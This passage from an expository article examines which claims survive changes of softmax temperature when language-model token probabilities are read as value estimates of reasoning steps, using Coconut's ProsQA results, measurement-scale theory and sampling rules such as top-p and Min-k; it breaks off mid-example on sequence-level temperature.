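# Softmax probabilities as value estimates: ordinal and cardinal readings

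## What does it mean to read a softmax probability as a value?

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add to one. Read literally, each probability is an estimate of how likely that token is to come next. But when the text is a piece of reasoning, the possible continuations include different steps towards a solution, and some researchers read the probability of a step as the model's estimate of how promising that step is. If one step has probability 0.33 and another 0.16, they infer that the model estimates the first to be more promising, and perhaps about twice as promising.

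The order of two steps' probabilities is enough to say which step the model favours. Saying that it rates one step twice as highly as the other also requires the sizes of the probabilities, which depend on the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can change without retraining it.

### Logits, softmax and temperature

The network's raw output is a list of scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, explain a logit as a measure of fit. The network has one vector for the context (the input plus whatever tokens or hidden states come before the next token) and one vector for each token, and the logit is the inner product of the two. A logit can be negative, and the logits for one context do not add up to anything in particular, so a further function has to turn them into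 probabilities. In language models that function is nearly always the softmax, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, p_i is its probability, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The temperature T is a positive number that divides every logit before the exponentials are taken. The name "temperature" comes from physics, where Ludwig Boltzmann used the same formula in the 1860s to turn the energies of a system into probabilities, and where a hotter system is more random.

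Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. At T = 2 they flatten to 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186, and at T = 0.5 they sharpen to 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. As T grows, all three probabilities approach one third, and as T shrinks towards zero, the top token's probability approaches 1. Cotterell and colleagues also prove an equivalent description of the softmax that makes the role of T clearer. The softmax is the probability distribution that maximises the average logit plus T times the entropy, a measure of how evenly the distribution spreads. A higher T therefore gives more weight to spread and less to the logits.

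Doubling all the logits, to 4, 2 and 0, while leaving T at 1 again gives 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, the same result as lowering T to 0.5. Changing the overall size of the differences between logits (the logit scale) is therefore equivalent to changing the temperature. Adding 100 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged because the extra factor cancels between the top and the bottom of the fraction, so a logit of zero has no special meaning.

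### What a value function is

The idea of value comes from the study of games, search and reinforcement learning. A value function takes a position and returns a number for how good it is. In chess, that number could be the chance of winning from the current board. For a reasoning model, the position is a partial solution, and the value of a candidate step is usually the chance that reasoning onward from that step reaches the correct answer.

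*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduces ProsQA, a dataset of questions about invented categories. Each question lists statements such as "every terpus is a gerpus" and then asks which of two categories a named individual belongs to. The statements form a graph with an average of 23 nodes and 36 links, and answering the question requires finding a path from the individual to one of the two categories.

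In one of these puzzles, Tom is both a terpus and a dumpus. Dumpus is a dead end. Terpus leads to fompus, gerpus, brimpus and lorpus. Brimpus leads directly to the right answer. Gerpus leads to either brimpus or lorpus. Lorpus is a dead end, and fompus leads only to another dead end.

Suppose someone solves the puzzle by picking among the available links at random. From brimpus this person always succeeds, so its value is 1. From gerpus the chance of success is one half, so its value is 0.5. Fompus and lorpus have value 0. Terpus has the average value of its four continuations, (0 + 0.5 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.375, and dumpus has value 0. For a reasoner who never makes a mistake, terpus, gerpus and brimpus all have value 1, since the answer can be reached from each of them. The values differ even though the graph is the same, because a step's value depends on who does the rest of the reasoning.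 Anyone who reports a step's value should therefore specify that reasoner.

The puzzle also shows that values are a different kind of object from softmax probabilities, which cannot add to more than 1. Gerpus and brimpus each have value 1 for the faultless reasoner standing at terpus, so the values of the four options add to 2. A model that split all its probability evenly between these two good steps would give each 0.5, although neither can fail.

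### Coconut and its implicit value function

The best-known case of the value reading concerns Coconut (Chain of Continuous Thought), a model that Hao and colleagues introduced in December 2024. Most reasoning models write out each step in words before giving the answer. At every position, the network computes a hidden state, which is a long vector of numbers. It then converts this vector into logits, converts the logits into probabilities, and selects a token to use as its next input. Coconut skips the steps after the hidden state and feeds the vector itself back in as the next input, so a step of reasoning takes place without producing a word. Hao and colleagues call such a vector a continuous thought.

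Hao and colleagues started from GPT-2, a small, older language model, and trained it in stages on puzzles with written solutions. In the first stage, the model saw the full solution in words. In each later stage, they replaced one more written step, counting from the beginning, with continuous thoughts, and scored the model only on the remaining text. The training therefore rewarded whatever helped the model predict the rest of the solution, without directly pushing a continuous thought to encode the step it replaced.

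A hidden thought has no text, so it is hard to tell what the model is doing. One way to investigate is to apply the output layer to the hidden state anyway and see which tokens it produces. On a word problem whose solution is 3 × 3 × 60 = 540, the first thought decoded into tokens such as "180" and "9", which can both be intermediate results in that calculation.

For ProsQA, the authors used a less direct method, which produced the numbers discussed here. They let the model take k hidden steps, then forced it back into language by inserting the marker that ends the hidden phase. In a written solution, the first step has the form "Alex is an A" and the second has the form "every A is a B". After one hidden step, the model should therefore continue with the second sentence, and the word it uses for A shows where the first step led. They read off the probability of each word that could fill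 that position instead of having the model choose one.

An invented word such as "lempus" usually takes more than one token. The authors therefore multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in the name, each conditional on the tokens before it. Cotterell and colleagues describe this as the ordinary way to get a string's probability from a language model. In a made-up example, if the first token had probability 0.40 and the second, given the first, had 0.825, the name would get 0.33. So the published figure for a concept is generally a product of several softmax outputs, each from its own context.

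The paper's example is a puzzle about Alex whose right answer is "bompus". Alex's four children in the graph are the candidates for the first step. After one hidden thought, lempus had a probability of 0.33, grimpus 0.32, zhorpus 0.16 and sterpus 0.01. These add to 0.82, and the other 0.18 went to continuations that are not children of Alex. After two hidden thoughts, the candidates were Alex's grandchildren, and rorpus, a child of grimpus, had the highest probability at 0.87.

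Hao and colleagues suggest treating these probabilities as an "implicit value function", in which each concept's probability estimates how promising it is as a route to the right answer. It is implicit because nobody trained a part of the model to output values. Other systems have an explicit value function, such as a separate network that scores partial solutions or a prompt that has the model grade its own progress. Sterpus, a dead end, got 0.01, while the three children with more of the graph below them shared most of the rest. One step later, a single option had most of the probability. The reading is attractive because a search that drops bad branches and keeps good ones open would produce similar probabilities. Researchers dispute whether Coconut performs such a search, and *The Illusion of Superposition* (2026) reports that removing the hidden thoughts changed the predictions of such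 models by at most 1.0%.

### Four claims from the same numbers

Suppose that one accepts the value reading for the sake of argument. The three figures for lempus (0.33), zhorpus (0.16) and sterpus (0.01) then support at least four claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. Lempus ranks above zhorpus.
2. Lempus leads zhorpus by more than zhorpus leads sterpus (0.17 against 0.15).
3. Lempus is twice as good a step as zhorpus.
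4. Reasoning that goes through lempus reaches bompus 33% of the time.

The claim about rank is ordinal because it uses only the order of the numbers. The other claims are cardinal because each depends on size, whether as a difference, a ratio or a success probability. In conversation, people move from one claim to another without noticing. A phrase like "the model considers lempus about twice as promising" makes a claim about a ratio, though it sounds like a loose restatement of a ranking.

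The standard tool for sorting such claims comes from psychology. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, was responding to a committee of the British Association that had debated for seven years, without agreement, whether anyone can measure human sensation, such as how loud a tone seems. Softmax probabilities raise a similar problem, since people attach numbers to something they cannot observe directly and then argue over what the numbers mean. Stevens proposed to count any assignment of numerals by a consistent rule as measurement, and to ask instead what kind of measurement it is. The answer depends on which changes one can make to all the numbers at once while they still serve their purpose.

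The paper distinguishes four types of scale. A nominal scale, such as the numbers on football shirts, allows any change that keeps different players' numbers different. An ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, allows any change that preserves order. An interval scale allows multiplying every number by a positive constant and adding another constant, which is how Centigrade becomes Fahrenheit. A ratio scale, such as length, allows only the multiplication, as when converting feet to inches. These changes are now usually called permissible or admissible transformations. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement (1996)* restates the principle with inches and centimetres, which are equally legitimate, so a conclusion should not depend on which of them somebody used.

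A claim is meaningful, in this sense, if it stays true under every permitted rescaling. Suppose the temperature is 10 °C on Monday, 20 °C on Tuesday and 25 °C on Wednesday, or 50, 68 and 77 °F. On both scales, Tuesday is warmer than Monday, and the rise from Monday to Tuesday is bigger than the rise from Tuesday to Wednesday (10 degrees against 5 in Celsius, 18 against 9 in Fahrenheit). But "Tuesday was twice as warm as Monday" is true in Celsius and false in Fahrenheit, where the ratio is 1.36, because the ratio depends on where the scale puts its zero.

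Applied to the claims about lempus, the test gives a list of what each of them needs.

| Claim about the example | Weakest scale that supports it | Rescalings it must survive |
|---|---|---|
| Lempus ranks above zhorpus | Ordinal | Any change that preserves order |
| Lempus leads zhorpus by more than zhorpus leads sterpus | Interval | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant |
| Lempus is twice as good as zhorpus | Ratio | Multiplying by a positive constant |
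| Lempus succeeds 33% of the time | Absolute | None |

The last row goes beyond the types of scale that Stevens listed. Doubling all the figures would leave lempus about twice as good as zhorpus, but would raise its claimed success rate to 66%. A claim about success probability depends on the number itself, so it needs a scale that allows no rescaling, which later measurement theorists call an absolute scale.

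Psychologists routinely average scores that are only ordinal. Stevens accepted that they often learn something useful by doing so, and he meant his scheme as a caution about the conclusions rather than a ban on the practice. A researcher who averages Coconut's probabilities over a test set is in much the same position.

### Is temperature like a choice of units?

The scheme does not by itself settle which rescalings count for a language model. The obvious candidate is a change of temperature T, or equivalently of logit scale. People choose T for practical reasons, such as getting more varied text, and lowering it from 1 to 0.7 changes neither the puzzle nor the network's weights. If "lempus is twice as good as zhorpus" is true at one setting and false at the other, it seems to be a claim about the setting, just as "twice as warm" is a claim about the Celsius scale.

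One reply is that T = 1 might have a privileged place, because developers normally train a model at T = 1, and training adjusts the probabilities at that temperature to fit actual text. It would then be like absolute zero among the possible zeros for physical temperature. (Stevens thought that ratios probably do make sense on the absolute temperature scale.) Training may well fix what the numbers mean as forecasts of the next token, but the reply must also show that a good forecast of the next token is a good estimate of the chance of success. In Tom's puzzle it is not. The written solution goes from terpus to brimpus, so a model that forecast it perfectly would give gerpus a probability of zero, although a careful reasoner can reach the answer from gerpus too.

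This is why it helps to separate the question of whether a claim survives rescaling from the question of whether the number tracks value in the first place. A good answer to either tells us little about the other. Alphabetical order ranks Alex's four children as grimpus, lempus, sterpus, zhorpus. That ranking survives every change that preserves order, but it has nothing to do with reaching bompus. Conversely, if a model is perfectly calibrated at T = 1, meaning that its probabilities match the true success rates exactly, running it at T = 2 would generally give the wrong success rates, even though the network had learned the right ones.

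The Alex puzzle suggests the same gap. With one hidden thought, Coconut wrote out a path that ended at an irrelevant node, and with two it reached bompus. The most probable node after the second thought, rorpus, descends from grimpus, which had been 0.01 behind lempus one step earlier. So even if lempus stays ahead of grimpus at every temperature, grimpus may have been the better step. Lempus could have ranked higher because it appeared more often in that position during training, or because it was a likelier way to begin a sentence. Algebra can show whether a ranking depends on T, but finding out whether it is a ranking by value requires checking it against the graph, or running the model from each candidate many times and counting how often it gets the answer right.

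## Which claims survive a change of temperature within one softmax?

The simplest setting is a single context in which every candidate step is one token, so all the candidates share one softmax, with one temperature and one denominator. Changing the temperature then preserves the candidates' ranking and some other properties. When candidates take several tokens each, as Coconut's invented names usually do, changing the temperature can alter even the ranking.

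### What temperature does to a ratio

To compare two tokens, divide one probability by the other. Both have the same denominator, so it cancels:

p_i / p_j = exp(z_i / T) / exp(z_j / T) = exp((z_i − z_j) / T)

The ratio of two probabilities in a softmax depends only on the temperature T and the gap between their logits, so adding a constant to every logit changes no probability.

The order of the probabilities is the same at every temperature because T is positive, so (z_i − z_j) / T has the same sign as z_i − z_j. If token i has the higher logit, the exponent is positive and the ratio of token i's probability to token j's is above 1. If the logits are equal, the ratio is exactly 1, so tied tokens stay tied.

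Take again the three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0:

| | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first token | 0.867 | 0.665 | 0.506 |
| Probability of the second token | 0.117 | 0.245 | 0.307 |
| Probability of the third token | 0.016 | 0.090 | 0.186 |
| First divided by second | 7.39 | 2.72 | 1.65 |
| First divided by third | 54.6 | 7.39 | 2.72 |

The order is the same in every column, but the ratios vary widely. Someone who read these probabilities as values would call the first step 2.7 times as good as the second at T = 1, and more than seven times as good at T = 0.5. Halving the temperature squares every ratio, and doubling it replaces each ratio with its square root.

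Changing the temperature does not require the logits. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that it is enough to raise each probability to the power 1/T and divide by the new total. For T = 0.5, squaring 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 gives 0.443, 0.060 and 0.008, which add to 0.511. Dividing by that sum gives 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. A reader who has a full set of published probabilities for one context can therefore check whether any claim about them holds at another temperature.

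### An unknown temperature leaves more than a ranking

Suppose a reader has the probabilities but does not know the temperature. It is tempting to conclude that only the order means anything. But taking the logarithm of the ratio formula gives

ln(p_i / p_j) = (z_i − z_j) / T

and T divides every gap by the same amount. It therefore cancels when one gap is divided by another:

ln(p_a / p_b) / ln(p_b / p_c) = (z_a − z_b) / (z_b − z_c)

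In the example, both gaps are 1 at T = 1, 0.5 at T = 2 and 2 at T = 0.5, so their ratio is always 1. Logits of 2, 1.9 and 0 would produce the same ranking but a gap ratio of about 0.05, so no temperature turns one of these distributions into the other. At every temperature, the first token therefore leads the second by as much as the second leads the third, if the lead is measured in logits.

In Stevens's terms, the reader therefore knows the logits on an interval scale.

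Researchers usually know the temperature T because they chose it, but choosing T does not fix the scale of the logits, and changing that scale has the same effect as changing T, as *Manifold Trajectories in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) notes. Knowing that T was 1 therefore makes a ratio of probabilities no more meaningful, unless something else, such as the training objective, gives the logit scale a meaning.

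Changing the temperature can change which of two probability gaps is larger, though it cannot do this to logit gaps. Take the earlier claim that lempus (0.33) leads zhorpus (0.16) by more than zhorpus leads sterpus (0.01), and treat the three names as single tokens for the moment. At T = 2, their probabilities are proportional to the square roots of these figures, which are 0.574, 0.400 and 0.100. Before normalization, lempus now leads zhorpus by 0.174 and zhorpus leads sterpus by 0.300, so the claim is false. The order of the gaps already reverses at a temperature of about 1.1.

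Comparing log-probabilities gives the opposite of the original claim. The gap between lempus and zhorpus is ln(0.33 / 0.16) = 0.72, while the gap between zhorpus and sterpus is ln(0.16 / 0.01) = 2.77, nearly four times as large. This ratio is the same at every temperature. Anyone who compares differences between steps therefore has to specify whether they are differences in probability or in log-probability, because only the log-probability comparisons stay the same at every temperature.

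### Three kinds of ignorance

So far T has been unknown but the same everywhere. Suppose a second context has three candidates with logits 4, 2 and 0. If both contexts share one temperature, the top candidate's lead in the second context is twice that in the first, whatever T is, because T again cancels. Comparing leads can then support claims such as "the model has a stronger preference here than there".

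If the temperature may differ between contexts, this comparison fails. The same probabilities are also consistent with T = 1 in the first context and T = 2 in the second. The gap ratio within each context is still 1, but gap sizes in the two contexts have no fixed relation. Such differences in temperature occur in practice. Mattei and Loureiro describe calibration methods that use a neural network to set a separate temperature for each input, and a model's own logit scale may also vary between contexts.

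*Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?* (Papamichalis and Ruane, 2026) proves a related result for attention weights, the softmax probabilities inside a model that determine how much it draws on each earlier token. The paper measures the distance between two sets of weights using logarithms of ratios. Applying the same temperature T to every set multiplies all these distances by 1/T, so their ranking stays the same, including ties. If each set has its own temperature, the ranking may change.

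Not knowing how logits relate to value is a more serious problem. Suppose better steps always have higher logits, but we don't know how much better they are. The value might be a logistic function of the logit, exp(z) / (1 + exp(z)), in which case logits of 2, 1 and 0 correspond to success chances of 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50. The second step then leads the third by more than the first leads the second, although the logit gaps are equal. Or the values could be 0.90, 0.20 and 0.19, with nearly all of the difference between the first and second steps. The two assignments share only the ranking given by the logits, so we can't tell from the logits alone which is right.

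The table sorts claims by what each kind of ignorance does to them. "Lead" means a difference in logits.

| Claim | One unknown T for all contexts | A separate unknown T for each context | Value is an unknown increasing function of the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ranks above B in the same context | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| A leads B by more than B leads C in the same context | Survives | Survives | Fails |
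| A leads B in one context by more than C leads D in another | Survives | Fails | Fails |
| A is twice as good as B | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| A's value is above 0.5 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| A succeeds 80% of the time | Fails | Fails | Fails |

"Fails" means that the claim can be true under one admissible setting and false under another, so the numbers alone cannot support it. Knowing the true temperature would resolve the failures in the first two columns as far as the logits are concerned, but not those in the third. A researcher who knew T exactly could say how much more probable one step is than another, but not how much better it is. Even the top row of the third column assumes that value increases with the logit.

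### Thresholds, entropy and cumulative mass

People rarely report bare ratios. More often they apply thresholds to the probabilities, for example discarding every step below 0.05 or stopping the search once one step passes 0.5. In the three-token example, the top token's probability is above 0.5 at all three temperatures in the table, but it falls to 0.448 at T = 3. A rule that stops the search at 0.5 would then give a different result, even though the logits had not changed.

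Entropy, which researchers often use to measure the model's uncertainty, also changes with T. With natural logarithms, the example has an entropy of 0.44 at T = 0.5, 0.83 at T = 1 and 1.02 at T = 2, against a maximum of 1.10 for three equally likely tokens. So a claim that the model is "quite sure" at one step because the entropy is under 0.5 depends on both the temperature and the logits.

The combined probability of the top few tokens also changes with temperature. The two most likely tokens have a combined probability of 0.984 at T = 0.5, 0.910 at T = 1 and 0.814 at T = 2. Temperature does not change which two tokens these are.

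This affects top-p, a common sampling rule that keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.85, it keeps one token at T = 0.5, two at T = 1 and all three at T = 2. If the kept tokens were described as "the steps that the model considers viable", the number of viable steps would depend on the temperature. Min-p, another common rule, keeps tokens whose probability is at least a given fraction of the top token's. It doesn't use cumulative totals, but it still depends on temperature because it uses a ratio of probabilities. With a fraction of 0.1, it keeps the third token at T = 1, where the ratio is 0.135, and drops it at T = 0.5, where the ratio is 0.018.

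### Why lowering the temperature always concentrates the distribution

These quantities do not change haphazardly. Mattei and Loureiro explain that lowering the temperature concentrates a softmax distribution in a strong sense known as majorisation. To compare two distributions this way, sort each from its largest probability to its smallest and add up the running totals. One distribution majorises the other if its running total is at least as large at every position. The example gives

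- T = 0.5: 0.867, 0.984, 1
- T = 1: 0.665, 0.910, 1
- T = 2: 0.506, 0.814, 1

so each colder distribution majorises the warmer ones. Albert Marshall and Ingram Olkin first derived the general result in 1965, while working on inequalities for matrices.

The ratio formula is enough to prove this. Each of the top k tokens has a logit at least as high as that of any token outside the top k, so the ratio of its probability to the outside token's grows or stays the same as T falls. No outside token can therefore gain relative to the top k as a whole, so the top k's total probability cannot fall. This holds for every k, as majorisation requires.

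Mattei and Loureiro use an equivalent definition that covers many measures of concentration at once. If any convex function is applied to each probability and the results are added up, the sum is at least as large for the colder distribution as for the warmer one. Squaring is convex, so the sum of squared probabilities rises as T falls, from 0.386 at T = 2 to 0.511 at T = 1 and 0.765 at T = 0.5. This sum is the chance that two independent draws produce the same token. The function p ln p is also convex, and its sum is negative entropy, so entropy falls as T falls too.

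*Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026) gives a direct proof for the squares that also shows how temperature affects individual tokens. As the temperature falls, a token gains probability if its logit is above the current probability-weighted average and loses probability if it is below. The top token therefore always gains, unless all the logits are equal, but a runner-up can gain or lose. With logits of 2, 1.5 and 0, the middle token has a probability close to 0.333 at very high temperatures, then 0.363 at T = 2, 0.348 at T = 1 and 0.265 at T = 0.5. Its probability rises and then falls, although its logit and rank stay the same. If this token were a reasoning step, a change in its probability after a change in T would not indicate whether the model's evaluation of the step had changed.

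Mattei and Loureiro also describe temperature scaling geometrically. Among all distributions with a given entropy, the tempered one is closest to the original as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. (The result assumes a single most likely token and no zero probabilities.) For example, lowering T to about 0.25 turns probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 into the closest distribution with an entropy of 0.9. Temperature therefore makes a distribution more or less confident while changing it as little as possible. But if one token is even slightly ahead, a low enough temperature can bring its probability arbitrarily close to 1, so a high top probability on its own is weak evidence that the model found a step much better than the alternatives.

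Majorisation applies to a single softmax but does not carry over to averages across many inputs or to whole sequences of tokens, where Mattei and Loureiro found that a higher temperature can reduce entropy.

### Temperature is the only linear rescaling that is safe for the top choice

Temperature scaling is a special case of matrix scaling, which multiplies the list of logits by a matrix W and adds a list of constants b. Each new logit is a weighted sum of all the old ones plus a constant. Researchers use matrix scaling to make a classifier's probabilities more accurate, but it can easily change the ranking. For example, adding 1.5 to the second logit alone turns 2, 1 and 0 into 2, 2.5 and 0, which makes the second token the most probable.

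Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only adjustment of this kind that always preserves the top choice. More exactly, suppose that for every possible list of logits z, the largest entries of Wz + b are in the same positions as the largest entries of z, including when there are ties. Then each new logit must have the form

new z_i = βz_i + c

where β is a positive number and c is the same for every token. The value of c may depend on z, but because it is common to all tokens it cancels in the softmax, which leaves only β, or 1/T.

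The proof uses ties in simple lists of logits. If every logit is zero, all the tokens must still tie after adding b, so every entry of b must be equal. With three or more tokens, if three logits are 1 and the rest are 0, those three must still tie. If only two of them are 1, those two must still tie. Subtracting the equations for two tokens from those for three shows that the omitted token must contribute equally to the new logits of the other two. So changing one token's logit must change the new logits of all the other tokens by the same amount. A list of all ones then shows that each token has the same extra effect, β, on its own logit. Finally, a list with a single 1 shows that β is positive, since otherwise that token would not stay on top. The case of two tokens needs a similar, shorter argument.

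For the value reading, the theorem limits which corrections count as a harmless change of units. A researcher could subtract a different constant from each name's logit, for example to correct for how often each name appeared in training. This may well be sensible, but it is not a change of temperature, and it can change which step comes first. A ranking that is the same at every T can therefore still depend on whether such a correction is made.

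The theorem requires the top choice to stay the same for every possible list of logits, so a matrix that violates its condition can still preserve every top choice in a particular dataset. The theorem also covers only linear adjustments. A linear adjustment that always preserves the top choice also preserves the whole ranking and the gap ratios, but a nonlinear one can preserve the ranking while changing the gap ratios, as in the last column of the table above. For example, cubing the logits 2, 1 and 0 gives 8, 1 and 0, which keeps the order but changes the gap ratio from 1 to 7.

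### A sampling rule that uses only relative gaps

Gap ratios have a practical use in a sampling rule called Min-k. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Min-k Sampling*, designed it to prevent high temperatures from letting implausible tokens into the text. The rule sorts the logits from highest to lowest and looks for a cliff, a place where they drop sharply. For each position i, it calculates

w_i = (l_i − l_(i+1)) / (i × R)

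where l_i is the i-th highest logit and R is the difference between the highest and lowest logits. Dividing by i gives more weight to drops near the top. The rule then keeps every token above the position with the largest w_i.

With logits of 2, 1 and 0, both drops are 1 and R is 2. The weighted drops are 0.5 after the first token and 0.25 after the second, so Min-k keeps one token. Dividing all the logits by T also divides the drops and R by T, so the scores don't change and Min-k still keeps one token. Top-p with p = 0.85 kept one, two or three, depending on T. Ding and colleagues prove the invariance this way. The choice of position would be invariant even without R, because R is the same at every position and doesn't affect which weighted drop is largest.

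The proof does not cover the fallback that Min-k uses when the logits are so flat that no cliff stands out. The fallback keeps at least τ/R tokens, rounded down, where τ is a constant that Ding and colleagues set to 3. This minimum depends on the scale of the logits. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, R is 2 and the minimum is 3/2, which rounds down to 1. If the logits were first divided by T = 2, R would be 1 and the fallback would keep all three tokens. Min-k avoids this problem by choosing the set from the raw logits and applying the temperature afterwards. However, a different network with the same gap ratios but a smaller logit scale could still produce a different set.

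On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 model using top-p answered 76.3% correctly at T = 1, 46.6% at T = 2 and 2.5% at T = 3. With Min-k, it answered 77.4% correctly at T = 1 and 74.8% at T = 10. An earlier rule, top-nσ, is also scale-free because it measures each token's distance from the top logit in standard deviations. With that rule, accuracy was 73.8% at T = 10. Human raters showed no statistically significant preference between text from Min-k and text from top-nσ.

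These results support using relative gaps to separate plausible tokens from noise. They are much weaker evidence that a gap measures how good a reasoning step is, because a rule that excludes gibberish may still fail to distinguish a promising step from a dead end. The probabilities themselves still change with T under Min-k whenever it keeps two or more tokens that are not all tied.

### Renormalising over the candidates

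Many tokens in a vocabulary are not candidate steps, so researchers often discard them and rescale the remaining probabilities to add to one. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) did this in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* when they compared language models with human survey respondents. They applied a softmax to only the logits of the letters that labelled the answer options.

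Discarding some tokens and renormalizing multiplies every remaining probability by the same number, so their ratios don't change. If the third token in the running example is not a candidate, the other two go from 0.665 and 0.245 to 0.731 and 0.269 at T = 1, and their ratio is 2.72 before and after. The remaining candidates also keep their order and the ratios of their logit gaps. Discarding the other tokens before or after changing the temperature gives the same result.

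The individual probabilities do change. Alex's four children in the Coconut puzzle had a combined probability of 0.82. Dividing by 0.82 raises lempus from 0.33 to 0.40 and zhorpus from 0.16 to 0.20, though lempus is still about twice as probable. The puzzle and the model have not changed, so 0.33 and 0.40 cannot both be the chance of success from lempus. A researcher who wants to read such a figure as a success probability therefore has to justify the choice of candidates as well as the choice of T.

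Removing an entry and renormalising can also reverse which of two distributions has the lower entropy. Papamichalis and Ruane compare (0.95, 0.025, 0.025), with an entropy of 0.233, and (0.5, 0.4995, 0.0005), with an entropy of 0.697. After the first entry is removed from each and the rest renormalised, the first distribution is an even split with an entropy of 0.693, while the second has nearly all its probability on one entry and an entropy of 0.008.

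The same thing can happen in written reasoning, where many tokens are connecting words such as "wait" or "thus". *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026), by the same two authors, gives a constructed example of two positions in a chain of reasoning. At the first, the model is unsure whether to use a connecting word and which one, but the substantive continuation is nearly settled, with an entropy of 0.08. At the second, the substantive continuation is much less certain, with an entropy of 1.34. Yet entropy over the full vocabulary is higher at the first position. Someone using it to find where a model is choosing between reasoning steps would pick the wrong position unless they first decided which tokens count as steps.

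## When can a change of temperature alter the ranking?

Changing the temperature never reorders the tokens within a single softmax. But researchers who rank reasoning steps often compare products of several softmax outputs, sums over several wordings, or probabilities from different contexts. Changing the temperature can reverse any of these rankings, even though the logits stay the same.

### Names made of several tokens

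Suppose two candidate steps, A and B, each have a two-token name, and the model has only two options at each position. A's tokens have probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, and B's have 0.4 and 0.8. Multiplying each pair gives 0.30 for A and 0.32 for B, so B ranks higher.

Language-model software normally applies the temperature at each token separately and renormalises the probabilities each time. This is token-level temperature. At T = 0.5, it squares each probability and divides by the sum of the squares at that position:

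| | T = 1 | T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First token of A | 0.6 | 0.36 / 0.52 = 0.692 |
| Second token of A | 0.5 | 0.25 / 0.50 = 0.500 |
| **Name A** | **0.300** | **0.346** |
| First token of B | 0.4 | 0.16 / 0.52 = 0.308 |
| Second token of B | 0.8 | 0.64 / 0.68 = 0.941 |
| **Name B** | **0.320** | **0.290** |

A now ranks higher, although the order within each softmax is unchanged. The ranking switches at a temperature of about 0.73. At T = 0.7, a common setting, A is already narrowly ahead, by 0.320 to 0.316.

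The cause is the division at each position. Under token-level temperature, the probability of a name is

p_T(name) = p(name)^(1/T) / (Z_1 × Z_2 × ...)

where p(name) is the product at T = 1. Each Z is a normaliser: the sum, over all tokens that could come at that position, of their probabilities raised to the power 1/T. Both names start from the same context, so they share Z_1, which cancels when one name is divided by the other. But Z_2 depends on the first token. It is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 after A's first token and 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 after B's. The ratio is therefore

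p_T(A) / p_T(B) = (0.30 / 0.32)² × (0.68 / 0.50) = 0.879 × 1.36 = 1.20

Without the second factor, B would stay ahead at every temperature. The second factor helps A because the model was less certain of A's second token. *Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) writes each normaliser in terms of Rényi entropy, a family of measures of spread that includes ordinary entropy. When T is below 1, a more spread-out distribution has a smaller normaliser, so dividing by it raises the name's probability more.

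The effect is easier to see at very low and very high temperatures. As T approaches zero, the model takes the most probable token at each position, so it picks A's first token whatever follows it. At very high temperatures, each of the V tokens in the vocabulary has a probability close to 1/V, so a name of k tokens has a probability close to 1/V^k. Names with fewer tokens then rank above longer ones, regardless of how promising the steps are.

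A sequence with a large lead at T = 1 can also lose it at a lower temperature. Mattei and Loureiro construct a toy model that writes two binary digits. The first digit is 1 with probability 0.51. After a 1, the second digit is 1 with probability 0.51, and after a 0, it is 0 with probability 0.99. At T = 1, the sequence 00 has a probability of 0.485 and 11 has 0.260. At T = 0.05, 00 has 0.310 and 11 has 0.476. They use the model to show that raising a token-level temperature can make whole sequences less varied. When T rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the entropy of the sequence falls from about 1.08 to 1.05, because the first digit is more often 0, after which the second digit is nearly certain.

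Coconut's published figures, such as 0.33 for lempus and 0.32 for grimpus, are products of this kind. Suppose lempus was 0.40 × 0.825 and grimpus was 0.42 × 0.762, with one other token holding the remaining probability at the second position in each case. At T = 0.5, grimpus's product would then be about 5% larger than lempus's. These splits are invented but consistent with the published products, so we cannot tell from the products alone whether lempus leads at other temperatures.

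The published figures rule out some reversals. Alex's four children had a combined probability of 0.82, which left 0.18 for everything else. Their names start with different letters, so presumably with different tokens. The first token of sterpus therefore had a probability of at most 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19, and the first token of lempus had at least 0.33. Across all the possible splits, lempus stays ahead of sterpus at every temperature below 1. This isn't guaranteed above 1, because sterpus could have fewer tokens.

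### One temperature for the whole sequence

The alternative is to raise the probability of each complete sequence to the power 1/T and renormalise once over all sequences. This sequence-level temperature preserves the order of the sequences because they all share one denominator, as the tokens of a single softmax do. In the example of A and B, the four possible sequences have probabilities of 0.30 (A), 0.30, 0.32 (B) and 0.08. At T = 0.5 these become 0.312, 0.312, 0.355 and 0.022, so B still ranks first.

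In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) call the result of sequence-level temperature the power distribution, with exponent α = 1/T, and prove that lowering the token-level temperature does not produce it. The proof compares the weight that each method gives to the next token. A token's ordinary probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the sequences that go through it. Token-level temperature raises that sum to the power α, whereas sequence-level temperature raises each sequence's probability to the power α and then adds the results. The two methods therefore generally give different probabilities for the next token.

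Karan and Du illustrate this with a vocabulary of two tokens, a and b, and sequences of length two. The sequence ab has probability 0.40, ba and bb have 0.25 each, and aa has zero. (These add to 0.90, but only their relative sizes matter.) The first token is therefore more likely to be b, by 0.50 to 0.40. With α = 2, the weights of the two first tokens are:

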